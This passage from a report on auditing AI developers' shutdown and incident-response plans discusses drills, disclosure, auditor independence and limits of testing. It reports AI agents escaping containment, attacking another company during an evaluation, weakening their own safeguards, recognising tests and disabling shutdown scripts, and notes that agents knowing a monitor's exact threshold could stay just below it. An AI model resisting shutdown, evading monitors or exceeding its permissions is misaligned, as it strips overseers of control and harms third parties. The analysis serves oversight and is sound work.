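The case for giving incidents a lot of weight is that they involve real systems, staff who are tired or on holiday, and agents that are trying to get something done instead of following a script. An exercise designer would have struggled to invent the 27 June alert, in which responders correctly worked out what was happening and still let it continue.

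The fairest standard for judging a company's response to an incident is the deadline it wrote into its plan beforehand. If the plan had no deadline, a company that took five hours to stop its agents could call the response rapid, and a critic could call it a disgrace. The auditor can then record the time but should not call the result a pass.

The first account of an incident also comes from the company. OpenAI's statement of 21 July did not mention the June alert or the compromise in early July. In its August report, OpenAI described both and admitted that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. An auditor who had graded the response in July would have rated it too highly. Auditors can reasonably wait for the full report or mark their first grade as provisional.

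The hardest problem is that nobody can study an incident that nobody noticed. One partial remedy comes from the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose two teams separately search the same month of agent logs for escapes. The first team finds 12, the second finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12, so it seems to catch about half of all escapes. If its 10 are half of the total, there were about

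12 × 10 / 6 = 20 escapes.

The teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different escapes, so about 4 of an estimated 20 remain undiscovered. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but an escape that is hard for one team to find is probably hard for the other too, so 4 is more likely to be too low than too high. Even so, a company gives its board more information by reporting "16 found, and probably at least 4 missed" than by reporting only the 16.

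### Credit for stopping what should not have started

When a developer fails to contain an agent but then stops it, the stop is evidence for the developer's claim about execution, and the escape is evidence against its claim about containment. Similarly, a driver who falls asleep and wakes just in time to brake has shown that the brakes work, but nobody would call her a safe driver. A grader should record the stop and the escape separately and not add them together.

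A company should get some credit for stopping an incident, because prevention will sometimes fail and a company that recovers well is safer than one that doesn't. Refusing all credit would also give companies another reason to keep quiet about their incidents. Wijk and colleagues say they were aware while drafting their report that it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate.

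Handling real incidents well can also earn a company too much credit. If one company's agents escape three times in a year and its staff stop them each time, while another company's agents never escape, the first will look better prepared under a standard that gives high grades only for real stops. The second company should be able to earn the same grade for execution through live drills, and its better record on containment should still count in its favor.

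Credit should also depend on what the stop prevented. In September, a person ended a run that still had internet access, so that stop deserves some credit even though it was late. The 19 July stop ended the agents' activity inside OpenAI but came six days too late to protect Hugging Face. OpenAI can fairly cite the July stop as evidence that it could halt an evaluation, but not that it could protect another company from one.

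## Independent checks and the limits of disclosure

How much an outsider can verify depends largely on what the developer lets them see. OpenAI is the only source for the times of its response on 19 July. To check them, an outsider would need the company's logs, which OpenAI would have to agree to hand over.

### Six forms of access

A developer can be more or less open with an independent checker. In this table, each level of openness is usually more burdensome for the developer than the one above it.

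| What the checker gets | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the developer has published a trigger, an owner and a deadline | Whether the private plan is better or worse |
| The confidential plan | Whether each claim has a written procedure, and whether the procedures conflict | Whether staff know the procedures |
| Private interviews with staff | Authority: whether the engineer on call believes she may order a stop alone | Whether her order would work |
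| Drill records and raw logs | Detection, execution, coverage and staying stopped, in the drills on record | Drills that the company left out or made easy |
| Attendance at a drill | Whether the record matches what happened | How staff perform when they haven't prepared |
| The right to choose the time and scenario | How staff and systems cope with a test they didn't expect | Events that the checker didn't think of |

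Reading the confidential plan is useful because a public version can give a different impression. In August 2026, Anthropic stated in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and described it as more likely too high than too low, although the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which read the private version, thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Public summaries of shutdown times could have the same problem. For example, a developer might write "We stop agents within minutes" when eleven stops took three minutes and one took fifty.

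An independent reviewer who has the plan still needs answers from the company's staff. For a 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions behind METR's assessment, though METR could not publish the answers. A checklist would also work well for response plans, and could cover, for instance, whether the shutdown system shares any passwords with the machines it shuts down. But a written answer is only the company's own claim, so it is level 1 evidence until someone tests it.

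Interviews work only if staff feel free to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever account is correct, an engineer who has read about the dismissals may hesitate to tell a checker that nobody responds to weekend alerts. A developer can reduce that fear by stating in writing what staff may tell the checker and by keeping managers out of the interviews.

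Having an outside observer attend a drill doesn't by itself bring a claim to level 5, because the developer still designs and runs the drill. It makes a large difference if the observer can choose the time. Only about 40 of the 168 hours in a week are working hours, so a drill at a random hour has a 76% chance of falling outside them. A company that picks its own times may never hold a drill outside working hours.

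### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, is the closest thing so far to an outside check on several developers at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also supplied unpublished information about how their staff used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on what could be disclosed, and then wrote the public report.

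METR examined what harm the companies' own agents could do, whether they might attempt it and whether safeguards would stop them. Its main concern was a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without any person knowing or approving. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected agents to be able to make such deployments substantially more robust within months.

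This is good evidence about what responders might face and some evidence about whether monitors would notice it, but much less informative about the response itself. METR's summary does not list drill records or shutdown logs among the material that every participant provided. The evidence shows that a small rogue deployment was plausible in early 2026, but not how long any of the four companies would have taken to end one.

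METR also disclosed that any company could leave the pilot silently before approving the release of its information, so readers can't know whether another company started and dropped out. Participants could redact or anonymise what they had shared, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, to protect its relationships with them. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

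A board member at one of the four companies therefore couldn't tell from the public report whether her company's monitoring was the worst. She should probably ask management for the private report.

Two features of the exercise deserve copying. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR says improved on some earlier arrangements. METR also assessed each company's internal use of AI at a set time instead of waiting for a product launch. An assessment at launch would have come too late for the models behind the July attack.

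### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made the same pledge. By 15 October, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI was still finalising contracts with its assessors that month, CNBC reported.

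Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact what they write, but they may challenge the redactions publicly. Evaluators in the top tier, so far only METR, also get employee-like access. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

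Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The exclusion of privileged information could matter for response plans, because companies often have lawyers direct the investigation of a security breach, partly to keep the findings privileged. If Anthropic did this after an escape, METR might be unable to read the document that best explained why staff had failed to stop the agents. To address this, an agreement could guarantee the evaluator access to the original logs and alerts, even if what the lawyers later write about them is privileged.

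Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is generous, because bank examiners have legal authority and METR is there by invitation. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is probably right about a full audit, but checking a shutdown is a smaller job. Six people could choose a night, watch the drill and read the logs within a week or two. However, the terms Reuters describes concern access and publication, and don't include a right to call a drill.

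### Levels of assurance

Readers also need a way to tell a deep audit from a shallow one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings. Under this scheme, auditors use deep, secure access to unpublished information to verify a company's safety and security claims. They examine its products, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that wants outside audits of every frontier developer.

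According to Fortune (2026), level 1 involves some outside testing with limited access, much like the evaluations developers already commission. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI generally. A level 1 audit could easily examine a model thoroughly without checking the shutdown procedure, so a buyer who cares about shutdown has to ask for that check explicitly.

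Assurance levels describe how far to trust an audit, while the six evidence levels apply to individual claims. A deep audit might find that the restart rule exists only on paper, which would leave that claim at level 2. A narrow audit in which an outsider ran a surprise shutdown could raise the execution claim to level 5.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She thinks outsiders should concentrate on producing new evidence and publishing it. This is persuasive for a claim such as "our models are aligned", which has no settled test. It applies less to shutdown, because once a company has promised that every agent will stop within five minutes, a checker can find out whether they do.

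The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, is more reserved about outside checks. It accepts that they can build confidence in safety claims and add independence and expertise, but says they complement internal safety processes and cannot replace them. That is plainly true in an emergency, when the company's own staff have to stop the agents, but it doesn't follow that the same company's staff should assess the emergency drills.

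### The case for secrecy

Developers have a serious reason to keep parts of a response plan private. A thief who knows which alerts wake the on-call engineer will try to avoid setting them off. A model that encounters a published plan in its training data or on the web might do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

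Giving the plan to a checker also creates another place it can leak from. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in March and, in May, tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. It uses codenames for unreleased models and restricts the code for each evaluation to the people working on it (METR, 2026). A developer could go further and let the checker read the most sensitive parts of a plan only on the developer's own machines.

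Developers have a legal reason to keep specific promises out of their published plans, because laws like California's penalise a developer that breaks its own framework. Investors could add to the pressure, since shareholders of listed companies sometimes sue over statements that turn out to be misleading. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public in November. A cautious lawyer would cut any deadline from the published plan.

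Disclosure rules can discourage a company from looking for faults. METR acknowledged this danger in an early note on what developers should share, according to a summary by PulseAugur. For example, a company that must publish every failed drill on its website can most easily avoid embarrassment by holding fewer drills.

The case for disclosure is that outsiders can't judge a plan they haven't seen, and that secrecy benefits a weak plan at least as much as a strong one. Security engineers have another argument, which goes back to 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, because the enemy will eventually find out. By that standard, a shutdown that fails once its details reach the model is a poor one. OpenAI has described where Control Room blocks a model and how long the block can take, and a model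 that reads the description still can't produce output if the engine refuses its requests.

However, Kerckhoffs still wanted the key kept secret, and monitors resemble keys more than ciphers. If an alert goes off after 100 failed logins in an hour, an agent that knows the number can stop at 99. So the argument for openness is strong for the stop mechanism but weak for the alarm's exact settings.

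### What a company can publish

A developer can disclose part of its plan, deciding what to release by how much each item would help someone trying to defeat the plan.

| Item | What an attacker or a model gains | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger that names the harm, such as an agent reaching the internet | Little, since avoiding the trigger means staying off the internet | Everyone |
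| The exact settings of a monitor | A way to stay just below them | The checker |
| Dates and measured times of past drills | A rough idea of how long an attack could run | Everyone, once engineers have fixed any serious fault |
| The date of the next surprise drill | Time to prepare | The checker and one senior manager |
| How the stop works, in outline | Little, if agents can't change it | Everyone |
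| Passwords, network maps and unrepaired faults | A direct route in | The few staff who need them, and the checker where a test requires it |

Publishing measured times also eases the legal problem. A company that truthfully reports "In March the last agent stopped after three minutes" is describing a past result, not promising a future one. A plaintiff could still cite a published failure in a lawsuit. Legislators could reduce that risk by penalising companies that conceal a failed drill and protecting those that report one and repair the fault.

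This approach is weak because a company can choose which results to show. Suppose its shutdown procedure fails one time in four. If it runs 12 drills, it has only about a 3% chance of passing them all, but a better than 99.9% chance of passing at least four. If it can publish any four results, it can almost always present a perfect record. The remedy is to register each drill with the checker beforehand and publish every result, including those of drills that staff abandoned halfway.

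An auditor can also see everything and publish an opinion. Readers then get the auditor's judgment, as they did when METR studied a different subject, how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR spent more than eleven weeks on the study, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

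METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still can't check the reasoning, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

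That defence would be much weaker for a shutdown drill. A rival couldn't train a better model by learning that Anthropic stopped 1,000 agents in four minutes, or that two agents kept running. An auditor of a response plan should therefore expect to publish most of its measurements and withhold mainly the technical detail. An opinion that said only that the plan was adequate would give readers little more than the company's own assurance, so it should also list the claims the auditor tested, the access it had, the dates and the failures, and state whether the developer removed anything that affected the conclusion.

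The opinion of an auditor with full access can still be valuable if the auditor is free to disagree with the developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A board would find a similar opinion on a response plan very useful, for example if the auditor agreed that the shutdown switch works but doubted that anyone would press it in time.

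### Who pays the checker and who chooses it

Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR meets much of that standard. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free model access from these companies.

Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it might soften a finding to protect its other business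 with Anthropic.

An audit can be reliable even if the audited company pays for it. Listed companies pay the accountants who check their books, under rules that restrict what else those accountants may sell them. The Illinois audit law applies part of that approach to AI, but the developer still chooses the auditor, and an auditor known for failing developers on shutdown drills may get no work. A regulator could instead assign auditors from an approved list and collect the fees from developers, but someone would first have to train enough auditors.

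Evaluators can depend on developers for access as well as money. METR takes no fees, yet it held back some criticism in its May report partly because it needs companies to keep giving it access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the balance of power between evaluators and developers as lopsided. A legal right of access would help more than a larger grant, because evaluators would have less reason to withhold criticism if companies couldn't shut them out.

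Evaluators should also declare their interests. One of Guidelight's founders has declared equity in OpenAI, one of the companies that Guidelight grades. Guidelight scored public documents, so a reader who suspects that the shareholding explains OpenAI's lead over Anthropic on containment plans can search those documents for the plan that Guidelight failed to find. Readers could not check a confidential audit this way, so the same shareholding should disqualify someone from conducting one.

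## Why a passed test may not predict a real emergency

Even an auditor with full access and no conflict of interest can report only on tested conditions, and the next emergency may not resemble any of them. Developers can narrow most of the gaps between a test and an emergency, but they cannot rehearse some of the worst cases.

### Planning for the wrong emergency

The sociologist Lee Clarke, in *Mission Improbable* (1999), examined how governments and businesses plan for disasters such as a nuclear meltdown or a huge oil spill. He found plans that had no chance of working but reassured the public and the organisations themselves that somebody was in control. He called them "fantasy documents". Because the disaster is rare, people judge such a plan by how thorough it looks, and it can last for years.

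Grist (2010) applied the term to BP three weeks after the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Official investigations later supported much of the comparison. According to the Coast Guard's *BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Incident Specific Preparedness Review (ISPR)* (2011), BP's response plan met federal rules and regulators had approved it. BP had also planned for a much larger spill than the one that occurred.

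| | On paper | In the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| Oil escaping each day | 250,000 barrels in the regional plan, 162,000 for this well | About 60,000 barrels at first |
| Skimming oil off the water | Equipment rated at 492,000 barrels a day | About 3% of the oil removed |
| Length of the blowout | 30 days | Almost three months until BP secured the well |
| Capturing oil at the seabed | No requirement in the rules | About 17% captured, with devices designed after the blowout began |

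BP's planners had been cautious about the volume of oil and wrong about how well they could deal with it. The Coast Guard found that the skimmers' official ratings were highly unreliable as a guide to their performance. Many of its own staff, including people in prominent positions in the response, had never seen BP's plan. It's not clear how carefully anyone else had read it. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, an advocacy group, reported that the plan listed walruses among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, in PEER's *Did Anyone Actually Read BP’s Oil Spill Response Plan?*

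An AI developer that drills with ten times as many agents as it expects to face may still be unprepared for a long incident. If the real incident involves only 200 agents but lasts three weeks, the size of the drill won't help staff who have never practised handing over to the next shift.

Silicon Valley Bank's failure is a less clear-cut case. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which winds up failed American banks, requires large banks to plan for their own failure. The plan must describe how the FDIC could give depositors prompt access to their insured money and keep creditors' losses low. Silicon Valley Bank's *2022 Covered Insured Depository Institution Resolution Plan* (2022) was among 21 plans due by 1 December 2022. The FDIC (2023) published the public sections of those plans in January, and the bank failed in March.

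On the evening of 9 March, Silicon Valley Bank told the FDIC that depositors were withdrawing $42 billion. Regulators then worked "through the night" on a strategy, according to the FDIC chairman's testimony, as reported by S&P Global. A weekend search for a buyer produced one valid bid, and the FDIC set up a temporary bank while it sought other bids. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank Failures* notes that the FDIC does not usually use a temporary bank, and that this one took over uninsured deposits as well as insured ones.

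The three-month-old plan may have helped officials by describing the bank, but they still had to devise a strategy overnight. The organisation that has to carry out a plan also needs testing. *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024), by the FDIC's inspector general, later examined the agency's own readiness. An AI developer whose plan relies on a cloud partner should likewise test the partner.

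The best partial remedy is to have someone who didn't write the plan change one assumption at a time. She might keep the same 200 agents but make the incident last three weeks, or move it to a partner's machines. She should also ask who measured each number in the plan and under what conditions. Asking this about BP's skimmers might have revealed the problem before the spill.

### Models that recognise a test or resist a stop

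A model may also behave differently in a test, as Somani and colleagues warn. Needham and colleagues (2025) found that leading models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use far better than chance, though not as well as people. The exact rates are of limited use now because developers have since released several generations of models.

A model that recognises a shutdown drill might comply only because it is being tested. Suppose a company holds 100 drills, and the model recognises 80 of them and complies in all 80. If the stop fails in two drills, the failure rate looks like 2%. But both failures came from the 20 drills the model didn't recognise, so the rate in a real emergency could be about 10%. If none of the 100 drills fails, only those 20 are evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then about 14%,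 rather than the 3% it would be if all 100 drills counted.

Recognising a test can also make a model more dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were trying to pass an evaluation, and they might have had no reason to break in during an ordinary coding job. A developer therefore can't assume that its models behave most safely when they know they are being tested.

A developer can reduce the problem of models recognising tests by stopping real jobs at random without warning the agents, because there is then no drill to recognise until the stop arrives. For tests that need an invented scenario, evaluators can search the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test and report those runs separately, although this will miss suspicions that the model doesn't write down.

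Researchers disagree about how to interpret models that resist being stopped. Gruetzemacher cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues (2025) as a demonstration of shutdown resistance. The experimenters gave models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown script and kept working.

Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the models had received conflicting instructions, because the experimenters had also told them to finish the problems. When the DeepMind researchers stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the model they tested complied. On this reading, the models resisted shutdown in order to complete their task, and the experiments show no sign of a wish to survive. Schlatter and colleagues had found that explicitly telling models to allow the shutdown greatly reduced resistance,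 but did not eliminate it in every model.

The disagreement matters a great deal for predicting what more capable models will do, but less for a response plan, because a model that disables its off switch through a misunderstanding is still running. Real emergencies also involve many conflicting instructions. The agent's project manager may have told it to finish by morning, and the engineer who wants to stop it has no time to find and correct that instruction. The two OpenAI agents that weakened their own safeguards in October seem to have made this kind of mistake.

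DeepMind's result suggests that a developer can take an easy precaution by telling every agent in advance that a stop order overrides its task. The developer should then test a shutdown mechanism that the agent can't change, on the assumption that the agent will ignore that instruction.

### When old evidence stops counting

Evidence from a test can go out of date as soon as the developer installs a new model. Carlucci and colleagues point out that the developer's monitors remain calibrated to the old one. A monitor that learned to recognise one model's suspicious behaviour may not recognise the next model's.

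Other changes happen slowly. Staff grant an agent an exception to its usual permissions and never withdraw it. They delete an alarm rule because it has produced only false alarms. Agents write more code while the number of people reviewing it stays the same. Each decision may be reasonable, but Carlucci and colleagues argue that all of them respond to the same pressure to work faster, so several safeguards can weaken together. They have not confirmed that this happens inside any company.

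People's skills also fade. The Coast Guard found that its oil-spill programme had declined over the previous decade, partly because prevention had made large spills rarer, so fewer staff had experience of one. A reorganisation had also put newcomers into key positions. A developer that goes two years without an escape could have the same problem.

If drill results had a fixed expiry date, they would still count as evidence even if a new model were installed the day after the drill. The EU's Code of Practice suggests a better approach. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Code calls for lighter evaluations at "trigger points", which a developer can define by computing power used in training, stage of development or user access. Response plans could also have trigger points, after which earlier drill results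 would no longer count.

| Event | Claims that lose their evidence | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|
| A new model generation | Detection and staying stopped | Simulated attacks and restart attempts by the new model |
| A new class of tool, such as payments or administrator access | Detection, execution and side effects | A drill in which agents are using the tool |
| A new cluster or cloud partner | Execution and coverage | A live stop there, with a count of copies from network records |
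| A rewrite of the shutdown or password system | Execution and staying stopped | A live stop and an attempt to restart |
| Replacement of half the on-call team | Authority | A full-team exercise with the new staff |
| An escape by an untested route | Every claim that assumed the route was closed | A repeat of the attack on the repaired system |
| More permission exceptions than a limit set in advance | Detection and coverage | A review of the exceptions, then planted connections |

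When the evidence for a claim no longer holds, the claim should drop to level 2 (documented) until the company has repeated the test. Matching each event to the particular claims it affects keeps the amount of retesting manageable. For example, a new model doesn't invalidate the evidence that the engineer on call knows she may order a stop, or most of the evidence for a stop that works outside the model.

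The last row of the table requires the company to count its exceptions. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that auditors collect the number and age of exceptions, the time from alert to intervention, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. If a company can't produce those figures, an auditor can't tell how far its safeguards have drifted since the last drill. A calendar limit is still useful as a backstop for changes that nobody noticed.

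### Emergencies that nobody can stage

Some conditions are too dangerous to create for a test. A developer can't release a hostile model onto the internet to find out whether its staff could recapture it, but it can put a harmless program on a cooperating company's machine and measure how long its staff take to find the program, reach the machine's owner and have the program removed. This tests how well staff search and contact owners, but gives little evidence of how they would handle an owner who refuses to help or a model that moves during the search.

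A developer can't recall a model once strangers have downloaded its weights. A downloaded copy runs without contacting the developer, so the developer can't refuse requests or revoke access. Deleting the original from a website stops new downloads there, but anyone who already has the file can upload it somewhere else. Users can also keep the old version after the developer releases a corrected one. Nobody has a full list of the copies, so even if every known user agreed to delete the model, the developer couldn't prove that no copies remained.

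People may be able to regain control of a model even when they can't recall it. Gruetzemacher divides loss-of-control events into those where recovery would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. A very large model needs powerful computers, so authorities might be able to shut down the biggest installations while engineers repair the systems it attacks. That would be costly, and some copies would survive. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, make a similar distinction. Their middle category, "bounded" loss of control, covers great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. Their most severe category covers permanent catastrophes such as human extinction.

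For the impossible cases, Gruetzemacher argues that response plans cannot help and that effort should go into building resilience beforehand, such as hardware that makes autonomous systems obtain cryptographic authorisation before they act. A developer considering publishing a model's weights should therefore record the claim "we can withdraw this model" as false. No drill can change that, so the evidence for safety has to be complete before publication.

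Each developer can test its own plan, but several plans may rely on the same outside help, which could run short if those developers were attacked at once. Such an attack is hard to stage in a test. Oil companies had a similar problem in 2010. They shared stockpiles of cleanup equipment, and each counted the shared equipment towards its own legal requirement. When officials ordered all the equipment they could find to the Gulf of Mexico, some other regions had little or none left, and companies there no longer complied with their own plans.

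AI developers may share a cloud provider or a firm of security investigators. If five developers each expect 20 investigators from a firm that employs 40, all five plans can look sound even though the firm could serve only two developers at once. Developers can address this at very little expense by asking their suppliers how many other customers would need the same people in an emergency, then holding a joint tabletop exercise to establish who would get help first.

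Responders may also depend on the AI they have to switch off. One of Gruetzemacher's examples of accidental loss of control is a society that has relied on AI for so long that it has lost the skills to manage without it, or can't collectively decide to turn it off. The same could happen on a smaller scale at a developer whose security team uses the company's own model to read logs and write fixes. Shutting down the model would slow the investigation, so the team would have a reason to leave the model running.

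A developer can safely rehearse part of an emergency shutdown by cutting off responders' access to the model during an exercise while customers keep using it. If responders take 40 minutes to find a planted intruder with the model and nine hours without it, the plan needs a substitute for the model. An older model from the same company is a doubtful choice because it may share the fault that caused the emergency. A model from another developer, already installed and tested on real logs, would be better.

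### Hesitating over the cost

In a drill, everybody knows that stopping is at least a reasonable response. In a real emergency, the engineer on call has to stop something expensive on incomplete information. The harm from a needless stop is immediate and people will associate it with her, whereas if she prevents an attack, nobody may ever know how bad it would have been.

Carlucci and colleagues describe a version of this failure in which the responsible team correctly sees that it should shut down an agent, but the company takes so long to decide that the order arrives after the harm has occurred. A drill with an announced start time can hide this delay because the people who have to approve the shutdown are already standing by.

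Responders in the Gulf also faced contradictory information. Early public estimates of the leak ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 barrels a day, while officials had BP's worst-case figure of 162,000. According to the Coast Guard's review, officials withheld that figure, except in one public statement about a total loss of the wellhead, apparently to avoid a bad public reaction. The review also found that earlier exercises had not reproduced the intense political demands of a real spill.

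Commercial pressure can lead managers to stop AI agents too late even when they judge the odds correctly. Suppose an alert has a 10% chance of being real, stopping the agents would cost the company $2 million, and a real attack would do $50 million of damage if they weren't stopped. The expected damage from continuing is $5 million, so the company ought to stop. But if other people would bear 80% of the damage, the company's own expected loss is only $1 million, and a manager who considers only the company's accounts will let the agents run.

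This pressure may grow. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic incentives to push companies into using AI for higher-stakes work and giving it wider permissions. Each new use makes a shutdown more expensive. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill described a similar pattern in offshore drilling, where large profits and the lack of a major crisis had led to a false sense of security.

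Companies can give a drill some of the consequences of a real shutdown. The engineer can know that the alert is invented, but if she orders a stop, the company actually pauses the training run for an hour. She has to decide knowing that a stop will annoy a colleague. This still doesn't reproduce the uncertainty of a real alert, so the company should also study how staff respond to real alerts. If they usually take eight minutes to pause a cheap job and 50 minutes to pause an expensive one after equally serious alerts, cost is probably affecting their judgement.

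The board can also decide in advance how much a precautionary stop may cost. It might let the engineer on call order a stop that costs up to $5 million in computing time without approval. Another approach is to reduce the harm a stop would cause. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise drastic shutdowns if they know the harm will be manageable, so a tested backup for customers may speed up the decision as well as shorten the outage.

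### Whether testing is mainly symbolic

Someone who accepts Clarke's account could conclude that shutdown drills are mostly for show, because developers can rehearse the easy cases and show regulators the results without testing the emergencies that frighten people. The history of oil-spill exercises gives this view some support. A review of a 1996 spill in San Francisco Bay made 35 recommendations, and the Coast Guard's team judged that six of them, if implemented, might have helped in the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill. A 2002 exercise in the Gulf also identified problems that recurred in 2010.

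But the same review contains evidence that preparation works. The national response system had dealt effectively with about 1,500 spills a year since 1990. In 2010, its command structure largely worked as intended, and the team found that earlier events and exercises had helped parts of the response. Only one senior Homeland Security official had taken part in an exercise that March, and a few weeks later that official called the experience invaluable.

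A live drill also differs from the plans Clarke studied in that it can produce a result management doesn't want, as OpenAI's attacks on its own training environment did. Many failures in OpenAI's 2026 incidents were ordinary ones, such as an overlooked copy of a model and an automatic stop that didn't work. A simple test could have found either fault, and repairing such faults would prevent real harm even if no test can reproduce a catastrophe.

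The evidence favours testing for a limited purpose. Drills are good at finding broken switches, missing copies and confused staff. But sceptics are right that they provide almost no support for the claim that a company could recapture an escaped model much more capable than the ones it tested.

The greater danger is that a board will treat a good record in drills as permission to take risks the drills didn't cover. If 50 successful drills persuade the board to give AI agents administrator access, testing could leave the company less safe. The report to the board should list untested conditions alongside the results, and drills run before the agents received the new access should no longer count as evidence.

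A board can also check whether the company's testing has become symbolic by asking how many faults last year's drills found, and how many of those faults engineers fixed and retested. If the drills found the same faults as the year before, the company's plan is a fantasy document despite the regular drills.
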